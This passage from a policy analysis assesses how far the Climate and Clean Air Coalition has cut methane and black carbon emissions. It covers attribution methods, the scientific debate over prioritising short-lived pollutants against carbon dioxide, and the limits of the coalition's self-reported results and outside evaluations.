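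If the coalition made a difference, similar countries outside it should have done less. This was easier to check in 2013, before so many countries had joined. China and the big oil producers still outside are poor matches for members such as Ghana or the Maldives. It may be better to compare countries that joined early with those that joined late, or successful grant applicants with those that narrowly missed out. Another option is to compare sectors within one country, such as brick kilns that got help and coke ovens that didn't. In each case, the comparison group can also read the coalition's reports, which would make the coalition's effect look smaller than it is.

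**Rival causes.** Prices, treaties or domestic politics may be enough to explain a change. When gas is expensive, companies have a reason to fix leaks whether or not their government has a methane roadmap. If price was the whole explanation, companies in countries outside the coalition should have fixed their leaks too, and repairs should slow when the price falls. A smoggy winter before an election, a court case or an existing treaty duty can also prompt a government to act without the coalition. Sometimes these causes and the coalition both contribute. If a treaty obliges a country to write a plan and a coalition grant makes the plan better, the coalition deserves credit only for the improvement.

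### How evaluators put the evidence together

Two methods from programme evaluation are useful when nobody can run an experiment. In *contribution analysis*, the evaluator sets out each step by which the programme is supposed to work and checks the evidence for it. For the coalition, the steps run from a study to a law and then to lower emissions. A gap at any step weakens the account. For example, it is hard to credit a study with a law if the minister never saw the study. The evaluator then looks for other explanations, collects more evidence where the account is weak, and revises it. The result is usually a judgement about whether the programme was one of the causes, not an estimate of the tonnes of emissions it cut.

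*Process tracing* examines a single case in detail. The evaluator goes through minutes, drafts and interviews to find out who decided what and why, then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the coalition had made a difference, and how likely if it hadn't. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the coalition made a difference to a certain law. The figures below are invented, and each row starts again from 30%.

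| Evidence | How likely if the coalition mattered | How likely if it did not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help began before the first draft | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| The first draft came before any help | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| The law copies an emission limit from a coalition study | 60% | 10% | 72% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The copied limit is six times as likely if the coalition mattered as if it didn't, so the odds become 18 to 7, or a 72% chance. The estimate barely changes if the events happened in the right order, but if they didn't, it is very unlikely that the coalition mattered.

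Interviews need careful interpretation, because an official who hopes for another grant has a reason to praise the coalition, and a minister may prefer to claim the idea as their own. The most useful person to interview is often someone who opposed the law and can explain why it passed.

### A rule brought forward by two years

Suppose a rule cuts methane emissions by 10,000 tonnes a year from January 2020 to the end of 2039, or 200,000 tonnes in total. If the government would otherwise have introduced the same rule in January 2022, the coalition's help brought it forward by two years. The cuts from 2022 onwards would have happened anyway, so the coalition's contribution is 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 tonnes. Crediting it with all 200,000 tonnes would overstate its contribution tenfold.

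Everything depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Without the coalition | Saved by the end of 2039 without it | The coalition's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule in 2020 | 200,000 tonnes | 0 |
| The same rule in 2022 | 180,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| A weaker rule in 2022, saving 8,000 tonnes a year | 144,000 tonnes | 56,000 tonnes |
| No rule at all | 0 | 200,000 tonnes |

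The row with the weaker rule supports the point about quality. Making the rule a quarter more effective adds 36,000 tonnes over the 18 years from 2022, more than the two-year head start adds.

If the rule would never have passed without the coalition, the coalition can claim all 200,000 tonnes in a counterfactual sense, though so can every other essential participant. Even a 10% chance of this matters. If there is a 90% chance that the same rule would have passed two years later, the expected contribution is 0.1 × 200,000 + 0.9 × 20,000 = 38,000 tonnes, almost double the 20,000 tonnes for the delay alone. With a 50% chance of no rule, it is 110,000 tonnes.

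Much of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics is about this probability. It is probably low where a keen government had already drafted a law when it joined, and higher where earlier attempts had failed in parliament. Even then, "never" is a strong claim over twenty years, because governments change and equipment gets cheaper. For a difficult case, a ten-year delay may often be a more realistic guess, and would make the contribution 100,000 tonnes.

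These figures assume that landfill operators or gas companies obey the rule. If only half of the promised savings happen, every contribution in the table halves.

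## The view that short-lived pollutants are the wrong priority

The coalition mostly claims to make cuts happen sooner, but some climate scientists think that cutting methane or soot sooner does very little for the climate. They accept that governments can make these cuts cheaply, but object to treating them as urgent while carbon dioxide emissions are still high.

Raymond Pierrehumbert, then a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, put this view most bluntly. In *Short-Lived Climate Pollution* (2014), he called the benefits of early action "greatly exaggerated" and saw little to gain from cutting these pollutants before carbon dioxide emissions are close to zero.

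### Why delay costs less for methane

Methane has a lifetime of 12 years, so about 14% of any release remains after 24 years (e^−2). In the earlier example, the coalition's help kept 20,000 tonnes of methane out of the air in 2020 and 2021. Even if that methane had been emitted, about 90% of it would have left the air by 2050. If the rule had prevented carbon dioxide emissions instead, a good part of the reduction would still be lowering the amount in the air centuries later.

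The contrast also holds for permanent cuts. If a country emits one tonne less methane every year, the temperature settles slightly lower and stays there. The University of Chicago's *Reducing CO2 emissions must be priority in mitigating climate change, study says* describes this as a one-time, lump-sum benefit. Emitting one tonne less carbon dioxide every year avoids a little more warming each year.

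Suppose that warming peaks in 2080, and that a government cares only about how high the peak is:

| Start of a permanent cut | Methane: share of the full effect on the stock by 2080 | Carbon dioxide: years of emissions avoided by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 98% | 50 |
| 2050 | 92% | 30 |
| 2070 | 57% | 10 |

Delaying cuts from 2030 to 2050 loses about 7% of the methane benefit but 40% of the carbon dioxide benefit. Temperature lags behind the amount of gas in the atmosphere, so the real loss for methane is somewhat larger. Rogelj, Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same with a climate model in *Disentangling the effects of CO2 and short-lived climate forcer mitigation* (2014). Strong methane cuts lowered warming in 2100 by 0.3 to 0.7°C, and cuts postponed by three decades had a similar effect on the century's maximum warming.

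Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, therefore argued for a "peak CO2 first" strategy in a policy paper, *Short-Lived Promise?*. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Base greenhouse gas targets on science not expediency, says leading climate scientist* (2015), he wanted cuts in short-lived pollutants to become a crucial priority once carbon dioxide emissions were falling fast enough to give a realistic chance of staying within a fixed total. He thought putting them first favoured the present generation over the next. Bowerman, Frame and colleagues (2013) argued in *The role of short-lived climate pollutants in meeting temperature goals*, which Allen co-wrote, that early cuts may allow more time to adapt to warming but do not allow any delay in cutting carbon dioxide.

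The last row of the table shows that methane cuts can't be put off indefinitely, and their urgency depends largely on when warming peaks. The IPCC pathways that overshoot 1.5°C and then return to it need net-zero carbon dioxide by about 2060, according to UNEP's 2026 assessment. If warming peaked then, a methane cut that began in 2050 would have had only 57% of its effect on the stock, against 92% for one that began in 2030. Anyone who expects carbon dioxide emissions to fall that fast should therefore want methane cuts soon, even by Allen's reasoning. But without new policies, UNEP expects greenhouse gas emissions to keep rising, which would make the peak much later.

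### Whether one cut displaces the other

An early methane cut does harm only if a government makes it instead of a cut in carbon dioxide, which standard accounting allows. Yeo (2015), in *Cutting soot and methane distracts from 2C goal, says Oxford scientist*, explains that countries add up their gases by how much heat each traps over 100 years, which makes one tonne of methane equal to 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They can then meet a combined target with any mix of cuts. A government that has promised to cut 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent could stop a million tonnes of methane leaks and leave its coal plants running. It would meet its target, but a century later the carbon dioxide from those plants would still be warming the planet, while the methane, had it leaked, would not.

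Pierrehumbert proposed a different exchange rate, which equates a fixed quantity of carbon dioxide with a permanent change in yearly methane emissions. Allen wanted governments to keep a separate limit on carbon dioxide that they could not meet by cutting other pollutants.

There is little evidence that such displacement was happening. Asked for an example in 2015, Allen pointed to opponents of fracking who used methane leaks to argue against switching from coal to gas. But he also told Yeo that climate action had been too weak overall for trade-offs to become a large-scale problem. The coalition's budget is too small to displace much. Its work is most likely to have this effect in the national climate pledges it helps to write, where a ministry could use a methane target to justify a weaker one for carbon dioxide.

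### Black carbon is a weaker case still

A measure against soot can also remove the cooling particles released with it. Steven Smith, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested 1,458 combinations of assumptions about these particles. He reported some chance that a policy focused on black carbon would cause net warming, in his slides on the work, *Near-Term Climate Change* (Smith, 2015).

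Estimates of black carbon's own effect have also fallen since the coalition's early years. The usual measure is radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it gives off, in watts per square metre. In 2013 the IPCC put the forcing from black carbon emissions at about 0.64. Its 2021 assessment, still the latest, gives 0.11, with a range from −0.20 to +0.42, so it is uncertain whether these emissions warm or cool the planet. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the newer one also includes fast changes in clouds and air temperature. By comparison, methane emissions account for about 1.2.

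Those fast changes seem to greatly reduce black carbon's effect on surface temperature. *Weak global warming mitigation by reducing black carbon emissions* (Takemura and Suzuki, 2019) reports simulations in which the atmosphere adjusted quickly and offset most of the extra energy from black carbon. For the same initial forcing, black carbon changed surface temperature only about an eighth as much as sulphate, a cooling particle.

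Black carbon measures also overlap with carbon dioxide policy. Rogelj and colleagues estimated that 55–65% of the energy-related black carbon with the strongest warming effect comes from fossil fuels, which any serious climate policy would phase out anyway. In scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, a full package of black carbon measures lowered temperatures by 0.05 to 0.11°C by 2030, but lowered the century's peak temperature by well under 0.02°C. If governments also removed as much sulphur dioxide as they could, to prevent acid rain and lung disease, the loss of its cooling effect outweighed the gain from the black carbon measures.

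Even a real benefit would be hard to detect in global temperatures. According to *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, removing all human-made black carbon would make no statistically detectable difference to global temperature for a decade. For most pollutants, including methane and carbon dioxide, detection would take several decades even with very strong cuts. Evaluators therefore cannot use temperature records to check whether the coalition has slowed warming, and have to measure emissions and model their effect on temperature instead.

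### Why the estimates of avoided warming differ

The estimate of half a degree by 2050 helped bring the coalition into being. Later figures are mostly lower:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Warming avoided by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP and WMO, 2011 | 16 measures on methane and black carbon | About 0.5°C |
| Smith and Mizrahi, 2013 | Largest feasible methane cuts, no household coal or wood, clean road vehicles | 0.16°C (0.04 to about 0.35°C) |
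| UNEP, 2026, on the Global Methane Pledge | Methane 30% below the 2020 level by 2030 | At least 0.2°C |
| UNEP, 2026, on its full package | 25 measures, four of them aimed mainly at carbon dioxide | 0.34°C (0.1 to 0.6°C) |

The second row comes from Smith and Mizrahi (2013), in *Near-Term Climate Mitigation by Short-Lived Forcers*, who phased in their cuts between 2015 and 2035. Smith later explained the gap with a simple approximation:

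avoided warming ≈ fall in forcing × climate sensitivity × share of the response so far

Climate sensitivity is the warming that each unit of forcing eventually causes. The full effect takes time because the oceans respond slowly. In Smith's model, only 60% of the eventual cooling had happened by 2050, and he thought earlier calculations had oversimplified this delay.

The other large difference is the baseline. Smith and Mizrahi assumed that families would give up wood and coal stoves as they got richer, that vehicles would get cleaner, and that companies would stop some methane leaks because doing so was profitable, so those cuts don't count as effects of a climate policy. This is the same counterfactual problem that arises in judging a single law, but on a global scale, and it can shrink an estimate just as much.

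They called their estimate an upper bound because nobody is likely to make all the cuts they assumed, but they left out brick kilns, coke ovens and crop burning, which the 2011 package included, so theirs isn't simply the more cautious of the two estimates. The figure for the Global Methane Pledge is also higher than their central estimate for methane and soot together, so the disagreement is not only about black carbon.

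They also compared their result with a policy that cut all greenhouse gases, which would avoid 0.27°C of warming by 2050, according to a press release from Smith's laboratory, *Climate benefit for cutting soot, methane smaller than previous estimates* (2013). The comparison suggests that a general climate policy would provide much of the benefit that a separate campaign on short-lived pollutants could. It does not show that carbon dioxide cuts alone would do more by 2050, because the general policy also cut methane.

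Rogelj and colleagues found that cuts in methane, HFCs and black carbon would together avoid about 0.9°C of warming by 2100 if nobody cut carbon dioxide, but about 0.5°C if governments did. Drew Shindell, who chairs the coalition's scientific panel, was a co-author. He and the critics therefore agreed on more of the science than the public argument implied, including that cutting short-lived pollutants cannot replace cutting carbon dioxide.

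Shindell also co-chaired the 2026 assessment, whose full package avoids less warming by 2050 than the 2011 package was supposed to, even though it also halves carbon dioxide emissions. This is probably partly because it starts later and partly because the 25 measures cut sulphur dioxide, which has a cooling effect, by about 70%. Avoiding half a degree of warming by 2050 by cutting short-lived pollutants alone now looks too optimistic, and 0.15 to 0.35°C seems more reasonable.

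### The reply: near-term warming and health

Defenders of early action say the critics focus too much on peak warming. Warming before the peak also harms people, and faster warming gives people and ecosystems less time to adapt. Durwood Zaelke, whose institute is a partner in the coalition, told Yeo that losing "the near-term climate battle" would divert governments' attention and money to disaster relief. He also argued, in IGSD's *Cutting Short-Lived Climate Pollutants Best for Reducing Near-Term Warming, Impacts* (2015), that early warming could thaw permafrost, which would release more methane and speed up warming further. If that happened, a short-lived pollutant would have caused damage that continued after it had left the atmosphere.

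This argument is convincing for methane. Rogelj and colleagues found that strong methane cuts would slow the rate of warming by 25–40% between 2030 and 2050. It is less convincing for black carbon. Early measures would slow warming by 10–20% up to 2030 but raise the rate by about 5% over the next twenty years, because emissions would have fallen then anyway.

Cutting carbon dioxide can also slow warming within a few decades. In the same study, these cuts made almost no difference to the rate of warming before 2030. Between 2030 and 2050, however, the projected rate was about 0.15°C per decade on a path that kept warming below 2°C, compared with about 0.35°C on a path towards 4°C. Some of that difference comes from the drop in soot as fossil fuel use falls.

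The health argument doesn't depend on any of these temperature estimates, and the critics mostly accept it. Smith noted that his results didn't change the estimated health benefits. Health is also a reason to act early. A later methane cut can undo most of the effect of waiting on peak warming, but later cuts in smoke can't prevent the deaths it causes in the meantime.

According to UNEP, if Delhi met national air quality standards on schedule from 2026, its residents' cumulative exposure to fine particles would be 20% lower by 2040. An eight-year delay would halve that reduction to 10%. Worldwide, UNEP estimates that the 25 measures would prevent 144 million premature deaths by 2050. They would cost about 0.7% of global GDP in the coming decade and bring benefits worth about 2.8% of GDP by 2035. Most of the benefit in the early years comes from cleaner air, but the climate benefit later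 becomes larger.

These totals include the effects of many measures the coalition was not set up to pursue, such as replacing coal power with wind and solar. They also support action on some pollutants more than others. Of the 144 million deaths, fine particles outdoors account for 96 million and smoke in the home for 43 million. Ozone, which methane helps to form, accounts for only 5 million, though UNEP expects meeting the Global Methane Pledge to prevent 255,000 premature deaths a year. The main reason to cut methane is the climate, while the main reason to cut black carbon is health. Grouping them as "super pollutants" makes the climate and health reasons look equally strong for each.

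Finally, defenders deny that governments have to choose. "We can and must do both," Zaelke said in IGSD's reply to Allen, citing China's nearly US$300 billion plan to clean its air as evidence that governments were cutting air pollution while also doing more about carbon dioxide. Piers Forster, a climate scientist at Leeds who had taken part in early discussions of Allen's paper, also wanted cuts in both, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new report on greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). *Path to net zero is critical to climate outcome* supports them on the physics. Of the timelines it compares, early action on both methane and carbon dioxide leads to the slowest warming, the lowest peak and the least long-term warming. Pierrehumbert would probably not dispute that, but he worried that enthusiasm for the easier cuts gives governments an excuse to put off the harder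 ones.

### The 2016 proposal for a second target

The same worry came up at the coalition's Paris meeting in September 2016, in response to the scientific panel's draft paper, *Two Targets for Climate Action*, which set a goal of halving the rate of warming. Shindell argued that quick, visible benefits from clean air would create goodwill for the harder cuts, the opposite of what Pierrehumbert feared.

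The United States feared for the HFC talks and also warned against taking on too much too quickly. Norway was not ready to endorse the paper and asked how one global measure could capture regional differences. Canada feared a distraction from the Paris Agreement but still wanted action on methane and black carbon by 2030. New Zealand doubted there was any appetite for more global targets, and the Netherlands spoke of fatigue with setting them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

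Kenya, Zaelke's institute and the ClimateWorks Foundation, a climate funder, backed the idea. Sweden suggested calling the second target an "ambitious pathway" so that it would not compete with the long-term goal. Several participants thought it was too early to put the idea to ministers that November. Most of the reported objections were about diplomacy and timing, and few questioned the science. The same discussions also showed a limit of a voluntary body, because some participants wanted ministers to "share information" on their actions instead of "reporting" on them, so that nobody would feel bound to act.

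The scientists published their proposal the next year as *A climate policy pathway for near- and long-term benefits* (Shindell, Borgford-Parnell and colleagues, 2017). They called for cuts that would slow projected warming by 0.5°C over 25 years, the same figure as in 2011 but over a shorter period. They kept the draft's targets for methane and black carbon.

According to the coalition's account, the article also called for national pledges to list short-lived pollutants individually. Johan Kuylenstierna had made a similar request in Paris, so that countries could work out the net effect of their plans on climate and health. Separate figures would also partly address Allen's concern, because a government could no longer use a cut in methane to hide a failure to cut carbon dioxide.

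## What the coalition's own figures count, and who has checked them

Most of the evidence about what the coalition has achieved comes from the coalition itself. In December 2015 its partners adopted a reporting system, the Demonstrating Impacts Framework, along with a strategic plan for 2015–2020. The coalition's programmes for sectors such as waste, bricks and diesel, which it calls initiatives, tested the system in the second half of 2016. The final version came into use in June 2017.

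### How the coalition counts its results

The framework has 19 standard indicators, according to the coalition's *Demonstrating Impacts of Activities* (2017). Four measure outputs, such as hours of training. Ten measure outcomes, such as new laws, plans and technologies. The other five cover impacts on emissions, energy efficiency, climate, health, and farming and ecosystems.

The coalition uses the word "outcome" loosely. It counts press mentions, and initiatives can add likes and retweets. It also counts report downloads, although a download barely changes what anyone does. A rise in reported outcomes could therefore mean that more owners rebuilt their kilns or that more journalists wrote about kilns.

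The organisations that run the projects report to their initiative twice a year. Each initiative reports to the secretariat once a year, and the secretariat compiles the annual report, which partners see in draft. Partners can also report what they have done without the coalition's money.

Whoever reports a result is responsible for its accuracy and is supposed to attach evidence, such as a course's attendance list or the text of a law, so the secretariat can confirm that the course took place or that the law exists. But the process doesn't require an outsider to check the figures, or anyone to estimate what would have happened without the coalition.

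Initiatives have to report whether the coalition funded each result, "played a role" in it, or had no role. For example, if the coalition helps pay for a clean bus programme in Mexico City and the World Bank then copies it in ten other cities, the coalition counts as having played a role in all ten under the framework. That is fair if the bank got the idea from Mexico City, but not if it was already planning to buy cleaner buses. The coalition leaves this judgement to the people reporting because they know the work best, but they also have the most to gain from a generous answer.

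The coalition openly reports results to which it "contributed", not only those it caused directly. This is a weaker standard than comparing results with what would have happened without the coalition, because it allows the coalition to count a law that would have passed on the same day anyway.

Baselines don't solve this problem. The baseline for a training programme can be zero, and for laws it can be the number that already exist in the sector. Both describe the situation before the project started, which may be very different from what would have happened without it.

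A single law can also appear in the figures up to three times. It counts as "developed" once a government has formally presented a first draft, as "adopted" once the responsible authority has enacted it, and as "implemented" once it has a plan, money, staff and some visible results. If all three happen within one reporting year, the law counts once. But if a government presents a draft landfill rule in March 2017, enacts it in September 2018 and puts it into practice in early 2020, the rule counts in three different years, and anyone who adds up the annual totals will count it as three laws. The coalition tells its initiatives to avoid double counting when they combine years, but readers who have only the totals cannot.

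An initiative can also report one achievement under several indicators. If a ministry's staff attend a course, set up a methane unit and draft a rule, the initiative can report a training, a strengthened institution and a law, which are all real but are stages of the same achievement.

The coalition acknowledges many of these limits. It notes that a count of laws does not show how well governments enforce them, and that its own role "might be difficult to accurately determine". It also recognises that counting institutions could encourage projects to reach as many as possible at the expense of quality. It therefore wants every number to come with a short written account of what changed, when, why and with what effect. These accounts are probably more useful than the totals, because an evaluator could use their dates to check whether the coalition's help came before a government's decision.

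### A year of results, 2016–2017

In the coalition's annual report for 2016–2017, it put the finished framework to use. It received almost 400 entries, but about 150 of them came from partners describing new actions outside the coalition's activities. The other 250 or so came from its initiatives:

| Type of result | Reported for July 2016 to June 2017 |
|---|---|
| Training | About 5,300 people, 8,115 person-days |
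| Reports, guidelines, tools and scientific papers | 43 |
| Political and public events | 61 |
| Strengthened institutions | 115, of which 38 were new to the coalition |
| Policies and plans | 19 |
| Laws, regulations and standards | 11 |
| Funding raised for work beyond the initiatives' own | About US$0.7 million |

Initiatives reported most often on training, then on reports and tools, events, and strengthened institutions. The training averaged about a day and a half per person, which may be enough to explain why soot matters but probably not to teach someone to compile an emissions inventory.

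The 19 policies and plans consisted of eight strategies, eight action plans, two policies and one programme. The coalition helped to pay for 13 of them and "played a role" in the rest. The 11 laws, regulations and standards were in eight countries and included drafts as well as adopted measures. *SNAP Initiative progress report* (2017), which covers national planning, likewise combines results the coalition paid for with indirect ones.

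The US$0.7 million in the last row of the table is relevant to the coalition's claim to be "catalytic". It is less than a fifth of the secretariat's 2017 budget of about US$3.8 million. Initiatives also secured US$6.5 million in co-funding for their own activities, but US$6 million of that came from oil and gas companies for methane studies. The US$0.7 million may be too low, since the coalition separately lists a British pledge of 4.5 million, in an unstated currency, for cleaner brick kilns in Nepal. Even so, this year's figures seem to provide little evidence that small grants were attracting large investments.

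The coalition lists only three kinds of result as "demonstrated impacts": a cut in methane reported by oil and gas companies, savings of US$53 million at a Mexican oil and gas facility, and almost US$13 million in extra income for brick makers. The last two don't measure pollution. It also lists "potential impacts", including 1.4 million premature deaths that its global strategy for low-sulphur fuel could prevent by 2030 if countries carried it out in full. The framework allows initiatives to report projected impacts as well as achieved ones, and the largest numbers on the page are projections.

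The coalition was only five years old at the time, and training and plans usually have to come before laws. The 2025 annual report is a better test of whether laws followed, because the coalition was by then more than a decade old.

### Are the 153 strategies adopted or expected?

According to the summary at the start of its 2025 annual report, the coalition has supported 91 countries since 2022 and committed US$51 million to 196 projects, which contributed to 153 national and sectoral strategies "that have been adopted or are under implementation". In the report's results section, however, 153 is the number of strategies that the coalition expects countries to have endorsed and implemented by 2028 as a result of all its projects.

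These statements are hard to reconcile. The version with the later date is almost certainly right, because the coalition explains in the results section that most of its projects are still running. The summary may have been meant to say that work on 153 strategies had begun, but as written it presents a forecast as an achievement.

The coalition lists the results of finished projects separately:

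| | Expected by 2028 from all projects | From projects finished by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 196 | 28 |
| Strategies and plans | 153 | 50 (14 national plans, 23 methane roadmaps, 13 sector plans) |
| Laws and regulations | 37 | 4, including policies |
| Better systems for measuring and reporting emissions | 46 | 3 |
| Plans for raising money | 33 | None listed |
| New technologies or practices adopted | 29 | None listed |

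The totals for finished work are consistent with the coalition's lists of countries with national plans and those with roadmaps. Eight countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, have both a plan and a roadmap, so the 37 documents cover 29 countries.

About 14% of the projects have finished. They have produced a third of the expected strategies, if roadmaps count as strategies, but only 11% of the expected laws and 7% of the expected measurement systems. If the other 168 projects produced results at the same rate, the coalition would have 350 strategies and plans and 28 laws. The target for strategies therefore looks easy, and the one for laws somewhat ambitious.

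This projection is crude. The coalition says its early projects were meant to lay foundations, and that later ones concentrate more on policy and regulation. In 2024 it launched a programme with the Clean Air Task Force, a campaign group, to help up to 20 fossil-fuel-producing countries design and implement methane regulations. If that programme goes well, it alone could produce more than half of the 37 laws. However, the four finished results include policies as well as regulations, so fewer than four may be binding rules.

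These results are also difficult to compare with earlier ones because the coalition has changed what it counts. Its published figures show 11 laws, regulations and standards supported in a single year, 2016–2017, but only four policies or regulations in the four years to 2025. The earlier figure includes drafts and laws in which the coalition merely played a role, while the later one covers only finished projects, so its work on laws has probably not fallen that far. Similarly, the coalition used to count people trained and now counts "government stakeholders with improved capacity", of whom it expects 644 by 2028. Changing the indicators may have been sensible, but nobody can now use the published totals to tell whether the coalition is getting better at its work.

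The figure of 91 countries includes every country that received support, whether or not the support achieved anything. The US$51 million averages about US$560,000 per country over four years. *Our Impact*, a page on the coalition's website, says its support has "contributed to national policy advances and mitigation activities in more than 90 countries". If these are the same countries, the coalition is treating help with a policy as proof that the policy advanced. The page gives no total for the emissions avoided.

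The coalition could clear up most of this by publishing a list of the 153 strategies with each one's name, date and current stage. Its framework has required initiatives to collect this information since 2017.

### Following four countries from plan to emissions

The coalition describes its national planning work in more detail than its totals. By September 2017 it had allocated US$7.3 million to this work, and by March 2022 it had worked with 37 countries. Each country estimates its emissions by source. Officials and researchers then enter possible measures into the planning software LEAP-IBC, which projects future emissions and estimates how cutting them would affect health, crops and temperature. They choose the best measures, and ministers endorse the plan.

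Ghana drew up a plan with 16 measures, including getting two million fuel-efficient stoves to households, producing 10% of electricity from renewable sources, cutting forest burning by 40% and running soot-free buses in Accra. Someone could later check whether Ghana met these targets. The government included several of the measures in its national climate pledge. Daniel Benefor, the environment official who worked on the plan, said the analysis covered both "existing commitments" and additional policies, so some of the benefits would probably have come anyway.

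The coalition's 2022 account of Ghana ends with Benefor looking for money to carry out the plan. By the end of 2025, the coalition had added a methane roadmap, another planning document. Ghana was also one of the eight countries where the coalition supported a law, regulation or standard on diesel, waste or bricks in 2016–2017. But the coalition does not link that measure to the plan or report how many of the two million stoves people received.

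Côte d'Ivoire started working with the coalition in 2015. The country's plan could cut black carbon emissions by 59% and methane by 34% if the government carried out every measure. Chris Malley of the Stockholm Environment Institute, which helped with the work, sees a lasting benefit in the country reusing the analysis for its climate pledge. Officials no longer need separate consultants for climate and air pollution, and ministries are more likely to act on an analysis they helped to produce.

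This is a plausible benefit, and it would not show up in a count of plans. Since then the coalition has helped Côte d'Ivoire with a methane roadmap and another climate pledge. After ten years, its published record for the country consists of a plan, two pledges and a roadmap, with no budget or measured fall in emissions.

**Nigeria** made unusually specific promises in its climate pledge, committing to cut black carbon by 42%, methane by 28% and HFCs by 2% by 2030. It estimated that acting on these pollutants could save 30,000 lives a year. Halima Bawa-Bwari, then acting director of the environment ministry's climate change department, said that household measures would do the most visible good, especially for children.

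Household cooking is also the area in which the coalition's reports cover Nigeria for the longest period. In 2016–2017 the coalition helped to write a strategy for introducing cookstove standards. Eight years later, it was still mainly helping with planning. In 2025 it announced a project to add electric cooking to the implementation plan for Nigeria's clean cooking policy and to write funding proposals for it. Nigeria now has a national policy, which is more than a plan, although the coalition does not claim to have brought it about. But according to the coalition, more than 90% of the population still relies on wood, charcoal and similar fuels.

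Action on these pollutants was already legally binding in **Mexico** by 2015. The coalition lists a national plan, a methane roadmap and help with a climate pledge for Mexico among the work it has completed since 2022. This work cannot have led to the earlier legal duty. It may help the government fulfil that duty, but that would be a smaller contribution than the one usually described, in which a plan leads to a law.

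None of this shows that the plans failed. Ghana may have distributed the stoves, and Côte d'Ivoire may have cut its methane. Finding out would require national budgets, official records of new laws, and emissions inventories from before and after each plan. The coalition's reports mostly don't cover what happens after the government takes over the work, when the results would start to matter.

National inventories can miss real cuts in emissions. Many poorer countries calculate methane from livestock by multiplying the number of animals by a standard figure for each type. Under this method, giving cows better feed does not change the national total, so a government can only show a cut by having fewer cows. The coalition helped the Central African Republic switch to a method that uses the country's own data on its animals. Such projects do not cut emissions themselves, but they are needed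 to tell whether other projects have.

Even a measured fall in emissions could have more than one cause. In Mongolia, an assessment supported by the coalition found that the country's climate pledge could cut black carbon emissions by 12%. Adding the measures Mongolia was already taking or planning against air pollution would raise the cut to 26%. If black carbon did fall by 26%, more than half of the cut would come from those additional measures.

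### What the coalition added to climate pledges

By the end of 2025, 83% of the countries in the Paris Agreement had climate pledges with measures in sectors that emit methane, according to the coalition's annual report. The coalition calls this an increase of more than 70% since before 2020. If that means 70% more countries, just under half of the countries in the agreement had such measures before 2020.

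The coalition helped 21 countries with their latest pledges, and another ten whose pledges had not come out by the end of the year. The Paris Agreement has about 195 parties, so 83% is roughly 162 of them. If all 21 countries would have left methane out without the coalition's help, the share of parties including it would still have been about 72%. If the 17 countries that the coalition had helped by March 2022 were all different from these 21 and would also have left methane out, the share would have been about 64%. The direct help probably raised the share by much less than these figures imply, because partners that received no grant were also including methane in their pledges.

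This calculation leaves out the coalition's indirect influence. The coalition published guidance in 2024 on including these pollutants in pledges, and held workshops at regional climate meetings in 2025. Governments that never received a grant could have used either. But the Global Methane Pledge, other donors and cheaper ways of finding leaks drew attention to methane in the same years, so the coalition probably wasn't responsible for most of the increase.

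A climate pledge can cover a sector that emits black carbon without aiming to reduce black carbon. The coalition found that 92% of countries include measures in their climate pledges aimed at sources that emit a lot of black carbon, but only 5% mention the benefit of reducing it. A plan to replace diesel buses would count towards the 92% even if the country had not considered black carbon. The methane figure is probably more meaningful, because climate pledges normally cover methane. But it also counts measures in certain sectors, so a country with a waste policy could be included without having a methane target.

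The 5%, or about ten countries, is more informative about the coalition. Few governments would write about black carbon in a climate pledge unless someone had suggested it, and the coalition has been suggesting it since 2012. Colombia, Chile and Nigeria set numerical targets for it, and a Colombian official credited the coalition with his country's target. This is fairly good evidence that the coalition changed what some pledges contain, though the small number of countries suggests that the idea has not spread very far.

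In one account of how the coalition helps, a participant from Zimbabwe said people consulted on the country's pledge "pretty easily agreed" to include these pollutants after hearing about the benefits for health and harvests. This fits the supporters' view that governments often lack information more than willingness. However, people also agree easily to things they don't yet have to pay for, and getting a ministry to fund the measures is harder.

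Comparing the 21 pledges with those of similar countries that received no help would better measure the coalition's effect. If the coalition's support matters, the 21 should more often contain separate targets for methane, measures against soot and estimates of what each measure would achieve. The coalition already analyses new pledges, so it should be well placed to make this comparison.

### Outside evaluations

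Canada, one of the coalition's founders and largest donors, has evaluated its own international climate work twice. The first evaluation, Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Evaluation of the Clean Air Agenda's International Actions Theme* (2016), covered April 2011 to June 2014. The consultancy Goss Gilroy carried it out with government evaluators. The evaluators concluded that Canada had met most of its objectives in international negotiations, but that it was difficult to tell how much this was due to its own efforts or those of any other country. They also noted that the programme had no performance targets.

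The second evaluation, described in Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Report on the Horizontal evaluation of the International Climate Change Cooperation* (2021), covered April 2016 to December 2019. It drew on documents, interviews with 58 people and three case studies. It reported progress within North America on subjects including short-lived climate pollutants.

Both evaluations assessed whether Canada's climate diplomacy served Canada's aims. Canada worked through the coalition, but also through the UN climate talks, a forum of energy ministers and several agreements with the United States and Mexico, so a favourable verdict on the whole programme is weak evidence that the coalition changed anything in Ghana or Nigeria. The evaluators also worked for a government that co-chaired the coalition for part of the second period, although they had no obvious reason to favour this part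 of the programme over others.

Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency published Shine's *Assessment of Actions to Support the Work of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition* (2018). As its title suggests, the study is about how to support the coalition's work rather than whether that work succeeds. The CoAct ratings are closer to an independent check, but they don't measure effects on emissions.

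The most relevant evaluation may be one that UNEP commissioned in 2025. In September of that year, UNEP (2025) advertised for a senior consultant to assess the coalition's work under its current strategy. The job was to use contribution analysis, and the questions included:

- what the coalition offers that other sources of support do not
- which of its methods have proved decisive
- how much progress it has made towards the emission targets in its strategy
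- whether it monitors its own work effectively and uses what it learns
- whether the consultants it places in ministries will have a lasting effect

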